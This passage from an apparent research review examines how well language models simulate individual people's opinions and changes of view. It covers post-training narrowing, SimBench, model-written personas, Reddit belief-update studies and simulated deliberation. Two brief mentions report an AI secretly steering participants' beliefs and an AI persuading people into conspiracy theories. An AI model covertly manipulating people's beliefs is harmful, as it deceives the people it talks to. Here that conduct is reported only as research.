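| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

The exact shares depend on which models take part. In the two-model networks, the model's share ranged from 2.3% to 25.2% depending on which model's runs were left out. Every four-model network included both the model that attracted the most comments and the one that attracted the fewest, which may account for some of the 31.7%.

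The wording of the posts shows the model's influence more clearly. A simple text classifier was 92% accurate at identifying which of the five models wrote a post, and 90% accurate for personas that were not in its training data. It was 33% accurate at identifying the persona, compared with the 2.3% expected by chance among 43 personas, so the personas also affected the wording.

This is indirect evidence about digital twins. The personas came from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so there was no human whose behavior could be compared with theirs. Popularity and wording are also different from opinions. Two models might express the woman's view of insects in very different words and still agree on what it is.

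The rotation itself would work well for reflective questions. A researcher could give 200 people's records to five models, ask each for a conclusion about insects, and measure how much of the variation in the 1,000 predictions comes from the person and how much from the model. If more of it comes from the model, the woman's predicted view depends more on which model is used than on who she is. If nearly all of it comes from the person, the predictions depend mostly on the records. But close agreement between models wouldn't prove that they are right, since they were trained on much of the same text and may share a prior.

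Researchers also need to vary how they write down the record. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) recommends repeating simulations with several models, with parts of the persona removed, and with the persona in a different format. It cites a finding that switching between prose and a bullet list can change how often simulated people cooperate by up to 76 percentage points. If a twin's conclusion changed with the formatting of the woman's interview, researchers could not use it to judge her opinion.

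### Testing people far from the average

A twin that stays near the average does well on most people, because most people are near the average too. To check for this, Di Cursi and colleagues divided users into the lowest quarter, middle half and highest quarter of trait scores. When GPT-4 answered one question at a time, its average error for openness was 0.50. The error was about 0.2 in the highest quarter, about 0.4 in the middle half, and about 1.1 in the lowest quarter, which is worse than random draws from the population. The users rated themselves as open-minded, with a median score of 4.25 out of 5, so a model that gave nearly everyone a high score would produce much the same errors.

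Even an ideal prediction from limited information about a person will stay close to the average, as with the slopes in Zhang and Ma's tests, so larger errors at the extremes don't always reflect a flaw in the model. The useful comparison is with a baseline that makes predictions for the same group of people without using information about each individual.

To rule out the thin record as the explanation, the team also gave the models each user's true scores on the five traits, with no posts, and asked for questionnaire answers to match. GPT-4 did this with low errors in all three groups for extraversion and neuroticism, but less evenly for the other traits. The smaller models' answers often drifted back towards the middle for at least one of the outer groups. Because the prompt contained the information the models needed, these failures came from how they used it. The Twin-2K-500 comparison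 couldn't separate that cause from missing information. All four models are old or small by current standards, and newer ones might succeed.

For the insect question, a researcher can look for people with extreme and relevant records. One might have campaigned against factory farming for years, and another might run a pest-control business and enjoy the work. If the model predicts nearly the same conclusion for both after a month of study, it may be pulling its predictions towards its prior, but a month of reading the same research might also bring the two people's views closer together.

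## What post-training and invented detail do to simulated opinions

If a model predicts much the same view of insects for the campaigner and the pest-control owner, its training may be the cause. Researchers can check this by comparing a base model with the assistant developers made from it, on the same question about the same group. They can also keep a person's basic facts fixed and let a model write more and more of the biography. Both changes shift the simulated opinions, even though real people's opinions haven't changed.

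### How preference training narrows and shifts answers

In preference training, raters choose between pairs of replies, and developers use these choices to fit a score that predicts which reply the raters will prefer. Further training then raises the model's expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. A number called β sets the size of the penalty.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, worked out what the best possible model under this rule would do when raters disagree. If a share p of raters prefers a reply to its rival, then:

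Probability of the reply ∝ (base model's probability of the reply) × p^(1/β)

Developers usually set β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the rule raises the raters' share to a power between 10 and 100. If β is 0.1, the base model is equally likely to give either reply, and 80% of raters prefer one of them, the tuned model gives that reply 99.9999% of the time.

Post-training also shifts the average answer. Suppose a base model rates the importance of insects at 70 half the time and 30 the other half, for an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 20. If 60% of raters prefer the reply that says 70, the tuned model gives that reply about 98% of the time. The average rises to 69, and the standard deviation falls to about 5. The model prior m in the earlier formula has therefore moved 19 points without any new data from the public.

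Raters also judge which reply is better for an assistant to give, and that may have little to do with how many people hold the view it expresses. Someone who doesn't care about insects may still prefer the reply that is kind and carefully argued. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a finding that raters tend to favour conventional replies, those the base model was already likely to produce, even when both replies are equally correct.

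The formula describes an ideal end point, and real training may end far from it. Some narrowing is also useful. In the preference data that Slocum's team used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and much of that was probably noise. Siding with the majority removes this noise along with the views of a minority who really do disagree.

### Other stages of training matter too

Instruction tuning, which usually comes before preference training, can narrow a model's answers just as much. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed a small open model, Olmo 3 7B, through each stage. They generated 16 answers to every prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

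One version of Olmo learned from worked reasoning that two other models had written. It lost 62% of the base model's diversity during instruction tuning and another 4 points during preference training. The other version learned from more varied examples. Its diversity was 38% below the base model's after instruction tuning, and it lost another 23 points during preference training. Both finished with just over a third of the original diversity. The second version started from the instruction-tuned copy of the first, so the two results aren't independent, but they suggest that the training examples matter as well as the method.

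On a set of prompts about contested values, the first version lost 78% of its diversity. The diversity measure treats texts about the same subject as similar, so it doesn't measure how many opinions were lost. In a separate check, this version's answers to these prompts still often contradicted one another.

Instruction tuning does not always narrow the answers. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that models' output can also be more varied than the human text it is meant to match, depending on the model and the data.

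### When the other side becomes hard to reach

A strong default would do less harm if a person's record could still override it. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) tested whether training makes this harder. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each end of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of three models towards one end.

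The copies that learned from examples soon chose the trained side on nearly all new questions, including those about work and family, which the team had kept out of training. With more training, the models also got worse at taking the other side when the prompt described it and told them to follow it. When they failed at this on multiple-choice questions, they gave the trained answer whichever side the prompt requested. Their ability to argue for the other side in their own words lasted longer, but it also declined.

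In most of the failures, the model also could no longer tell which option expressed the view in the prompt. The team gave the final Llama copies a little extra training on that task alone. Their ability to follow either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and their default stayed mostly the same. So a model can keep a strong lean and still represent the other side, at least when the prompt states what the other side values.

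Dierking and colleagues deliberately pushed each model in a single direction, whereas the training of a commercial assistant mixes many aims. Their results show what one-sided pressure can do, but not how much of it any particular assistant has had. If an assistant has had a lot of it on the treatment of animals, its twin of the pest-control owner might lean towards concern for insects no matter how clearly his record points the other way.

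### SimBench: agreement and disagreement

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared tuned and base models on a much wider range of questions, drawn from 20 datasets that include opinion surveys, moral dilemmas, gambles and personality tests. A model gets a description of a group and a multiple-choice question, and has to predict what share of the group chose each option. A perfect prediction scores 100, and giving every option an equal share scores 0. The best of the 45 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

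For 13 pairs, Hu and colleagues subtracted the base model's score from the tuned model's and compared the difference with how much people disagreed on the question. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is highest when answers are evenly spread. For two options, with a share p choosing the first, it is:

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

An even split between two options has an entropy of 1, a 90–10 split has 0.47, and a 99–1 split has 0.08. For questions with more options, dividing entropy by its highest possible value gives normalized entropy, which also runs from 0 to 1.

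Tuning raised scores by as much as 40 points on questions where nearly everyone agreed. The gain shrank steadily as disagreement grew and disappeared at a normalized entropy of about 0.8, which on a yes-or-no question is a split of roughly 76 to 24. When people were split more evenly than that, the base models did better.

We would expect this if tuning teaches a model to settle on a single good answer. A model that puts nearly all its probability on one option will be almost right when 95% of people choose that option, but seriously wrong when they split 55 to 45. Error on individual questions varies widely around this trend, though. A regression on entropy, the dataset and the model explained only about 17% of the variation.

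Hu and colleagues then tried to separate the harm from the benefit with a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate quantity, here the entropy of the model's own predictions, and the part that doesn't. Tuning lowered entropy by 0.11, and each full unit of entropy was associated with a score 15.6 points higher, so this narrowing lowered the score by 1.74 points. The rest of the effect was a gain of 6.46 points, which the team attributes mainly to better instruction-following, for a net gain of 4.72 points.

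These figures depend on how the team questioned the models. It read the base models' predictions from the probabilities they gave each answer letter, but asked the tuned models to write percentages. The +6.46 therefore includes whatever the tuned models gained from writing percentages. That gain may be large, because the tuned models did far worse, often scoring below zero, when the team read their answer-letter probabilities instead. The analysis also assumes that nothing else affects both the entropy of the predictions and the score. The crossover is harder to dismiss, because the tuned models lost on divided questions even with the method that suited them best.

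Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) made Centaur by fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 on Psych-101, a large collection of people's choices in psychology experiments. On SimBench, the base model scored 1.2, Centaur 8.5 and the ordinary instruction-tuned version 16.6. Like a base model, Centaur scored higher where people disagreed more, so learning from human choices seems to have avoided the narrowing. With the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the version tuned on human choices scored 14.5 and the instruction-tuned one −0.2, so general instruction tuning is not always the better choice.

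Centaur's record is also disputed. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that good results from a fine-tuned model mean little until someone has carefully examined its training data. SimBench is mostly unlike Psych-101, so it is a fair test in that respect. Centaur's score on it is modest.

### Answering as people and estimating how people answer

SimBench questions models in two ways, which correspond to two different tasks. A model can answer as one person many times, and researchers can count the answers. Or it can state directly what share of people would give each answer. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) called the first task emulation and the second estimation, and gave both to the same models.

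They think mixing up the two tasks explains why earlier studies disagreed. In 2023, for example, Santurkar and colleagues found that base models came closer to real survey results than tuned ones. Other early studies found that reordering or relabelling the options changed a model's choice. To avoid that problem, Grief-Albert and colleagues had the models emulate people in free text, without seeing the options, and had another language model sort the replies.

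The 59 questions came from a 2019 Pew survey of Americans on economic matters. The models answered as Americans in general and as six groups, such as Republicans, Protestants and people with upper incomes, with 100 replies per question. The table gives the average error, which is the share of answers that would have to move to another option to match the real ones. Predicting an equal share for every option gives an error of 0.271.

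| Model pair | Emulation, base | Emulation, tuned | Estimation, base | Estimation, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

The base models were better at emulation in all three pairs, and the tuned models were better at estimation in two. But on this measure, the base models' emulation was only about as accurate as an equal split, which it beat in 11 of 21 comparisons. It did better on a second measure, which gives credit for landing near the right option on an ordered scale. For two of the three pairs, asking the tuned model for percentages was the most accurate method. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger assistant that the team tested only on estimation, had an error of 0.142.

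The base models shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size, while the tuned models roughly doubled them. The tuned models also gave each group something close to a single answer. Their replies to any one question shared 8 to 14 times as much wording as the base models' replies.

Narrowing therefore need not bring the twins of the campaigner and the pest-control owner closer together. If the two people's records contain labels that the model associates with strong views on animals, an assistant may make the twins disagree more than the people do. The woman's record has no such label for insects, so her twin is more likely to stay near the model's default, or to take the view that goes with her politics.

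Grief-Albert and colleagues offer two explanations for the tuned models' results. The model may be playing an assistant who is playing a Republican, so that the same assistant character shapes every reply. Or post-training may make outputs less varied, with no character involved. Their data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

The prompts could account for some of the difference. Each base model continued a short interview in which the participant had just mentioned an attribute, such as being a Democrat. The tuned models were instructed to reply as a person with that attribute would, which somewhat encourages a typical reply. Some difference in prompts is hard to avoid because base models don't reliably follow instructions. Developers also keep their largest base models private, so nobody outside those companies knows whether the pattern holds for those models.

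### When a model writes the biography

Invented detail can change simulated opinions even when the model answering the questions stays the same. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, showed this by having six open models write about a million invented Americans. They began with combinations of age, sex, race and state from census data, 1,000 for each state. Then they let a model supply more and more of the description:

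1. The census facts alone, with nothing from the model.
2. Added facts from fixed lists, such as income, education and occupation.
3. Added details of a more personal kind, such as political affiliation and leisure preferences.
4. A free description of the whole person.

A model then voted in the 2024 presidential election as each of these people. When Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the descriptions and voted, the census facts alone gave the result closest to the real one. The vote moved left as the model wrote more, and with the free descriptions every state went to the Democrat. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections showed the same drift, although the real results were probably in the model's training data.

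The drift also appeared outside politics. With longer model-written descriptions, the simulated people more often chose an expensive, environmentally friendly car over a cheap ordinary one, thought the humanities more valuable than science and engineering, and preferred *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Li and colleagues had no human answers to these questions, so they could show that the simulated opinions shifted but not that they were wrong. For the elections, they could compare the simulations with real votes.

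The team also gave the people invented by one model to the other models and found the same kind of bias, so the descriptions themselves seem to be a source of the bias. They were full of words such as "love", "proud" and "community", and hardship was absent. Their tone became more positive the more the model wrote. The bias may also come partly from the political affiliations included in the third kind of description, since a model that assigns too many Democratic affiliations will get too many Democratic votes. One model, Yi-34B, however, leaned strongly to the right when it simulated the 2020 election.

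This experiment didn't compare base models with tuned ones, so it can't show that post-training causes the shift. It does show that details supplied by a model can steer a simulation while appearing to be facts about the person. In the study by Park and colleagues, the added detail came from the people themselves and made the twins more accurate.

### A balanced answer and a considered one

None of these experiments asked for a reflective view. Applying them to the woman's month of study is inference, and it could be wrong.

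To simulate the month step by step, the model would have to invent many details about her life. It might write that she visited a friend's beehives, was moved, and felt proud to have opened her mind. Each detail makes it more natural for the story to end with her being concerned for insects. Li and colleagues measured this kind of shift for descriptions of a person's life. A made-up account of her reading could well have a similar effect, though nobody has tested it.

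An assistant's style also makes its predictions of reflective opinions harder to judge. Asked whether insects matter morally, an assistant will typically set out the evidence on pain, admit uncertainty, and recommend modest caution. A thoughtful person might say much the same after a month of reading, so the answer sounds like a considered conclusion even if it has nothing to do with the person being simulated. Peng and colleagues found that their twins tended to sound informed and fair-minded. This tendency often shows up as an error on ordinary survey questions, but looks like success on reflective ones. A month of study may also leave a real person more dogmatic, or bored with the subject, and an assistant is less likely to predict that.

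Letting a model reason before it answers may not improve its predictions. On SimBench, reasoning lowered Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score slightly, from 40.8 to 39.5, and GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1. Hu and colleagues suspect that step-by-step reasoning is too rational to match the quick answers people give to surveys. Reasoning might be better suited to predicting a view someone forms over a month, but it would still depend on the model's judgment of which arguments are good.

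The choice between a base model and a tuned one depends partly on how much people would disagree after the month, which nobody knows. SimBench's results would favour a tuned model if study brought nearly everyone to the same view of insects, but a base model might better show the range of views if people remained as divided as they are on many moral questions.

There is still a good case for using a post-trained model. It can follow an instruction to rely on her interview and ignore a stereotype, though imperfectly. The base models in the Pew study gave unusable replies 13% to 21% of the time after a prompt of a line or two. Post-trained models also hold all the top places on SimBench. Their main weakness appears when they have to speak as someone. A researcher can avoid this by asking the model to estimate how many of a hundred people with a record like hers would reach each conclusion after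 studying insects for a month. Both studies support that approach for opinions that groups already hold, but neither tested it on one person's record or on opinions that people have yet to form.

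## Experiments in which people read something new and revised their views

Most of the evidence so far concerns views that people already hold. To test the third step of the ladder, a few teams asked people for their views, gave them something to read, asked again, and had models predict the second answer.

### Three Reddit comments and a second answer

The closest match to the woman's case is a preregistered experiment with 391 people in the UK, reported in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026). The topics were universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. For each topic, participants rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and reported how familiar they were with the topic. They then read three comments from r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where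 people invite others to argue against their opinions, and rated the statement again. They also ranked the comments by how convincing they were.

The team picked the comments by hand and put them into three packages per topic. One package leaned in favour, one leaned against, and one was fairly neutral. Each participant got one of the three at random. At the end, participants gave their demographic details and took a ten-question personality test.

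Six models then simulated each participant individually. For each topic, the model received the person's first rating, familiarity with the topic, demographics, personality scores and the three comments that person had read. It then had to give the second rating and rank the comments. Each model produced 1,173 simulated changes of mind, each paired with a real one for comparison.

| Model | Average difference (person minus model) | Average size of the error |
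|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The first column of numbers shows whether a model's ratings were too high or too low overall. Only Llama had a statistically significant bias in either direction, though GPT-5.2 came close. The last column shows how far the model's ratings typically were from the person's, in steps on the five-point scale. GPT-5 Mini had the second-largest errors but the smallest bias, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out.

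Biases on particular topics cancelled out in the overall averages too. Pohl and colleagues found differences between people and models when they split the results by topic and by package. The wording of the statement also affected some models more than it did people. Gemini's simulated participants lowered their support for basic income by 0.54 points if the statement favoured it, but by only 0.05 if the statement opposed it. Real participants lowered theirs by 0.43 and 0.36 respectively. A prediction about insects concerns a single topic with a single wording, so a lack of bias on average across several topics is not much reassurance.

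### Without the starting view

The models did much worse when they also had to predict the first rating. Given only the demographics, personality scores and familiarity, all six produced a distribution of first ratings that differed significantly from the real one, with too few people who felt strongly. When the models were then given the comments and started from these predicted ratings, all six produced significantly biased second ratings.

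The woman's twin would also have to make up her starting view before simulating the month. Asking her what she thinks today would easily fix this, because the answer would be her own, even if it is a passing thought.

Pohl and colleagues also removed the demographics, the personality scores, or both from the prompts of three models, keeping the first rating and the familiarity. These removals had no consistent effect on the bias. For GPT-5 Mini, the average difference was 0.011 with the full description and −0.005 with both parts removed.

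The likely reason is that these facts barely predicted how people would react. In a statistical model of the real participants' shifts, the first rating, the topic and familiarity were predictors, but almost no demographic or personality measure was. Yet agreeableness predicted the shifts of Claude's and Qwen's simulated participants, and ethnicity and education predicted those of GPT-5.2's. These models seem to have used generalizations about how such people change their minds that didn't hold for the real participants.

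None of this tests a rich record, such as a two-hour interview.

### Too many small changes

Even with participants' real starting views, the models predicted a different pattern of change from the one people showed. Participants often kept their first rating, but those who changed it tended to move further than the models predicted. The models predicted more one-step changes and too many neutral answers. Predictions can differ in this way without any overall bias. In an invented example, Tom and Ruth both strongly agree that everyone should receive a basic income, and both read the package that leans against it. Tom keeps his view, while Ruth drops two steps to neutral. The model predicts that each will move down one step, which matches their average change.

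| | Before | After, real | After, simulated | Person minus model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| Ruth | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The average difference is zero, so a test for bias does not detect a problem. The model also predicts the average shift correctly, at one step. But its predictions are a full step off for both people, and they leave out the main fact, that the comments persuaded one person and not the other.

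One step down is also a sensible guess if the model can't distinguish Tom from Ruth, but it misleads anyone who reads it as a description of Tom.

The obvious baseline for these experiments is to predict that nobody changes their mind. Its average error equals the average size of people's shifts. The main results don't include this baseline, but they give a standard deviation of 0.87 for the size of people's shifts. That would fit a group in which, for example, 60% don't move, 26% move one step, 10% move two, 3% move three and 1% move four. The average shift in such a group is 0.59, so predicting no change would beat all six models. The real average may be higher. Until someone checks the public data, an error of 0.64 is not evidence that a model can predict how reading changes a person's mind.

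### Simulation drift

Simulations of online debates usually run for many rounds, each starting from the views the previous one produced. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift", in which the simulated views move away from those real people would hold, so later rounds start from unrealistic views.

Suppose Tom reads a second package against basic income and again isn't persuaded. The real Tom still strongly agrees, but the simulated Tom starts this round at 1, and if the model moves him down another step, he ends it neutral. The model would then simulate his reaction to a third package as if he were undecided. Each error becomes part of the next prompt, much as in the earlier formula, where every step kept only 80% of a person's deviation.

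The team ran only one round, so drift over repeated rounds is a prediction from their results. The models did well on average when they started from people's real views and badly when they started from views they had made up. Those made-up views may be much less realistic than the views left after one or two simulated rounds, and nobody has measured how quickly accuracy falls as starting views become less realistic. But a simulated month of reading could easily have thirty rounds. A researcher could limit the drift by asking the real person for her view every few days and restarting from her answer, but she would then have to do the reading herself.

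### Larger models and later stages of training

Pohl and colleagues tested further models to see what makes a good simulator. In two families of open models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, larger models generally had smaller errors. The average error was 0.78 for the best Qwen model and 0.69 for the best Gemma model. Bias did not generally shrink with size. The Qwen models with 2, 4 and 122 billion parameters were significantly biased, while those with 0.8, 9, 27 and 35 billion were not.

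The team suspected that post-training makes models more agreeable and so more neutral. They compared versions of Olmo 3 from different stages of training and found no general trend towards more or less accurate simulation. This doesn't rule out an effect on neutrality, but it gives no reason to expect that a base model would fix the problem.

All the comments came from a public website, so they may have been in the models' training data, perhaps with other people's replies. That would probably make the models look better than they are.

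### Which arguments people find convincing

The models also failed to predict which comments each person would find convincing. Pohl and colleagues scored how closely each model's ranking of the comments matched the person's, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. All six models averaged between −0.04 and 0.02, about what random ranking would give.

The rankings were hard to predict partly because participants disagreed with one another. A comment that one person ranked first often came last for another, so there was little shared judgement for a model to learn. The models were much more consistent and tended to rank the same comments highly whoever they were simulating, so their rankings seem to reflect the model's own bias more than the person's preferences.

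A larger study looked at the same forum, where people who change their mind award a symbol called a delta to the reply that persuaded them. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, collected 3,016 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one had earned a delta. The researchers gave eight models one reply at a time and had them judge, in the role of the person who wrote the post, whether it had changed their view.

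The models were wrong 41% to 46% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin flip. The paper reports this as Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5. Pairs of models agreed with each other more, with kappas from 0.190 to 0.548.

Some of the error comes from the labels. A reply without a delta may have persuaded the author later in the conversation, or the author may never have read it. The models also had no information about the author except the post. Nobody knows the highest accuracy possible under these conditions, but it is presumably above 59%.

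The models differed widely in how often they accepted a reply. Half the replies in the sample had actually changed someone's mind, but the error rates imply that Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite accepted about 80% of all the replies and GLM-4.7 about 33%. If the woman's twin ran on one of these models, the choice of model could determine whether an article about bees persuaded the twin.

The phrasing of the task mattered just as much. Chen and colleagues repeated the test with the models as outside observers, predicting whether the reply had changed the author's view. All eight became less likely to say that it had. Gemini's acceptance rate fell from about 80% to about 20%, and its answers in the two roles matched only 41% of the time. Its overall error rate hardly changed, at 45.6% as the author and 46.8% as an observer. Asking a model to estimate how people answer, instead of answering as them, helped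 with the group opinions in the Pew survey, but here it replaced Gemini's bias towards accepting replies with a bias towards rejecting them.

Chen and colleagues also compared the features of successful replies for people and for models. Longer replies and replies with links did better with both. But people were more likely to award a delta to a reply that brought in new material, while replies that stayed close to the original post's wording did better with the models. Confident language helped with people but made no clear difference with the models. Replies that relied only on emotion succeeded with people 42% of the time and with the models 24%, though there were only about 60 such replies. Whether the post was about facts, values or what someone should do made no difference.

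If this pattern holds for readings about insects, a twin may underrate the one most likely to change the woman's mind. A vivid description of a cricket farm could affect her more than a careful review of the evidence on pain, but the twin would probably predict the opposite.

### Other people's opinions and conversations

Models may change their answers too easily when shown what other people think. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which people rated statements about immigration or oil and fuel, saw a few other participants' ratings and reasons, and could then revise their own. Twelve open models simulated 341 of these people from their demographics and personality scores.

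The models changed their ratings more than people did, and their changes were only weakly correlated with those of the people they represented. The models also moved more consistently towards the others. The correlation between how far someone was from the others and how they then moved was about 0.32 for people, higher for 11 of the 12 models, and as high as 0.55 for one.

These models started from their own guesses about the person's first rating, and even the best guesses correlated at only 0.31 with the real ratings. Pohl's models failed under the same condition, and some of the excess movement here may come from starting with the wrong rating.

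People also don't change their views in a series of small steps during conversations. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 argue with people and asked for their view after each of its messages. Of 84 people in one analysis, 44 barely moved, while the other 40 shifted a lot early on and then partly drifted back. Another language model rated how human the conversations and belief reports looked, giving real people 80.0 out of 100 and ordinary simulated people 64.7. A simulator that Moore and colleagues built, which keeps a separate numerical record of related beliefs and updates it after each message, scored 81.3. A high score means that a change of mind looks plausible, not that it matches what a particular person did.

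Models seem to predict somewhat better when they have a real conversation to work from. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,035 people who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, the model was secretly steering them. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Models predicted the shifts with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5, though some consistently overestimated the change and others underestimated it. The person's replies in a real conversation may show how she is reacting, but a model predicting the woman's month has no replies from her.

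### The same people months or years later

Panel studies, which survey the same people repeatedly, could test whether models can predict changes of view over a longer time. The ideal test would give a model someone's answer from 2019 and have it predict her answer to the same question in 2023. No published study seems to have done this.

The Dutch study by Jia and colleagues comes closest, but its later questions were different from the ones in the twins' records. If a twin answered one wrong, the person might have changed her mind, or the twin might have been wrong about her view all along. In the pandemic surveys, correct dates and events had barely affected accuracy. Zhang and Ma also tried false events and past dates, which slightly lowered one model's accuracy, so they did affect its predictions.

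The Dutch panel repeats its regular questionnaires, so the data for the ideal test already exist. The baseline would again be to predict no change. If 70% of people gave the same answer four years later, copying the old answer would be right 70% of the time. The test would be most useful for finding out whether a model can predict which people will change their answers, and in which direction.

Some changes in a simulated person's views would be noise. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) uses data from people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Their two answers fell on opposite sides of the midpoint 8.1% of the time. For simulated people built with several common methods, this happened 14.9% to 18.1% of the time on one model, although nothing had happened to them between the two answers. A method proposed in the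 paper reduced this to 7.4%. If a researcher asked the woman's twin for its view before and after a simulated month, some of the difference could be this kind of noise. The researcher could estimate how much by also asking the twin twice with no reading in between.

### From a few minutes to a month

Participants in these experiments read for only minutes and gave their second answer straight away, and little depended on that answer. Pohl and colleagues also avoided topics so closely tied to identity that people would refuse to change their minds. Someone who spends a month thinking about the moral standing of insects might have to reconsider what she eats or how she earns a living, which gives her reasons to resist a new conclusion that no participant had when thinking about penalty shootouts.

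In *Just the Facts* (2026), people who believed a conspiracy theory read a single AI message written to address that belief. Their belief fell by about 10 points, an estimated 79% of the effect of a full conversation. One well-chosen text may therefore produce most of the change that a longer exchange would, at least for factual beliefs and in the short term.

The choice of text can also determine which way people revise their views. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes experiments with people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. They were randomly assigned to talk to an AI that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The AI could talk people into the theory as well as out of it.

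In all the reading and conversation experiments, researchers or their AI systems chose the arguments, and the simulating models only had to predict people's reactions. To predict a person's reflective view, a model has to choose the arguments too. It will probably pick ones that it finds convincing and then simulate a reader who also finds them convincing, so errors in choosing arguments and errors in predicting reactions would reinforce each other. Researchers could separate the two by having people choose their own reading for a month and keep a list. One twin would get the list, and another would have to guess what the person read. If only the twin with the list predicted the person's conclusion well, the main problem would be the choice of reading.

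## Simulated deliberation compared with real people

Deliberative polls are the closest large-scale record of what people think after learning about an issue and discussing it. Organizers survey a random sample of citizens, give them information and arguments from both sides, have them discuss the issue in moderated groups and question experts, and then survey them again. This matches the fourth step of the ladder, where the woman spends a weekend discussing insects with a dozen strangers. Because the events are expensive, researchers have started to simulate them with agents, which are language models that each play one participant.

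*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) tests simulated deliberation in South Korea with six models. It checks whether the agents start with the public's opinions, whether discussion is what changes their opinions, and whether they end with the same opinions as a real panel.

### Before the discussion

The agents were 640 invented Koreans, balanced by sex, age, education and region, each with a short life story. They chose between two positions on each of eight policy questions from national surveys. The share of agents choosing a position differed from the survey result by an average of 31 percentage points for the main model, GPT-6-sol, and by 23 to 31 points for the other five models. For example, all of GPT-6-sol's agents preferred flexible working hours for parents to higher parental-leave pay, compared with 61% of people in the survey.

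GPT-6-sol's gap was 41 points with no description of the person, 30 with four demographic facts, and 31 with the life story added. The agents also often got the differences between groups wrong. In 110 comparisons, such as men against women on one question, they matched the direction of the real difference 49 times and reversed it 51 times.

### Removing the other participants

Jang and colleagues then put the agents in rooms of six, with three on each side of a question. In each of three rounds, every agent read the whole discussion and spoke once. A private survey recorded each agent's position before the debate and after each round. Between 35% and 50% of agents changed sides, and most rooms ended with a clear majority.

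To test whether the discussion caused this, the team reran the same agents in a "sealed monologue", where each agent saw only its own earlier turns. Every room started with three of GPT-6-sol's six agents supporting the first position, and the table shows how many supported it at the end.

| First position against its alternative | Debate | Sealed monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Environment over economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
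| Stronger penalties over voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Climate adaptation over energy transition | 5.95 | 6.00 |
| Renewable energy over recycling technology | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Childcare services over a better curriculum | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Tax benefits over cash support | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Easier housing loans over reserved housing | 5.70 | 5.55 |

Debates and monologues ended within half an agent of each other in five of the six models, averaged over the questions. The other participants still had a small effect on individual rooms. For GPT-6-sol, a room's debate differed from its monologue by 0.32 agents more than two runs of the same monologue differed from each other. Much of this extra difference came from the question about penalties, the only one on which the 640 agents had been fairly evenly split.

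Starting positions also often mattered little. On childcare, when all six of GPT-6-luna's agents began on one side, all six ended on the other.

The agents apparently had to write out their reasons before they drifted to one side. When the team repeated the survey with no speaking in between, 16% of GPT-6-sol's answers changed, but the rooms stayed close to an even split, so inconsistent answers don't explain the drift.

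Adding a sentence to the first prompt that told agents which side they had chosen in the survey cut the share who changed sides from 48% to 0% for GPT-6-sol, and from 40–49% to 0–15% across the six models. The agents' own earlier statements seem to have kept them from changing sides. In a follow-up with GPT-6-sol, agents who argued for an assigned side in an opening turn never left it, but 47% did when the team hid their own turns from them before the survey. Hiding the turns of another agent on the same side had no effect. The experiment doesn't show whether the agents were being consistent with their earlier words or treating the assigned side as an instruction.

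A researcher can make half the agents change their minds, or hardly any, by removing or adding a sentence, so neither result measures how open-minded real citizens are. The transcripts don't show this either, because two other language models rated the monologues at least as highly as the debates for reasoning, respect and concern for the common good.

The same control would work for the woman's simulated weekend. If her twin reaches the same conclusion without seeing the strangers' remarks, the cricket farmer had no influence on the prediction.

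### The Shin-Kori panel

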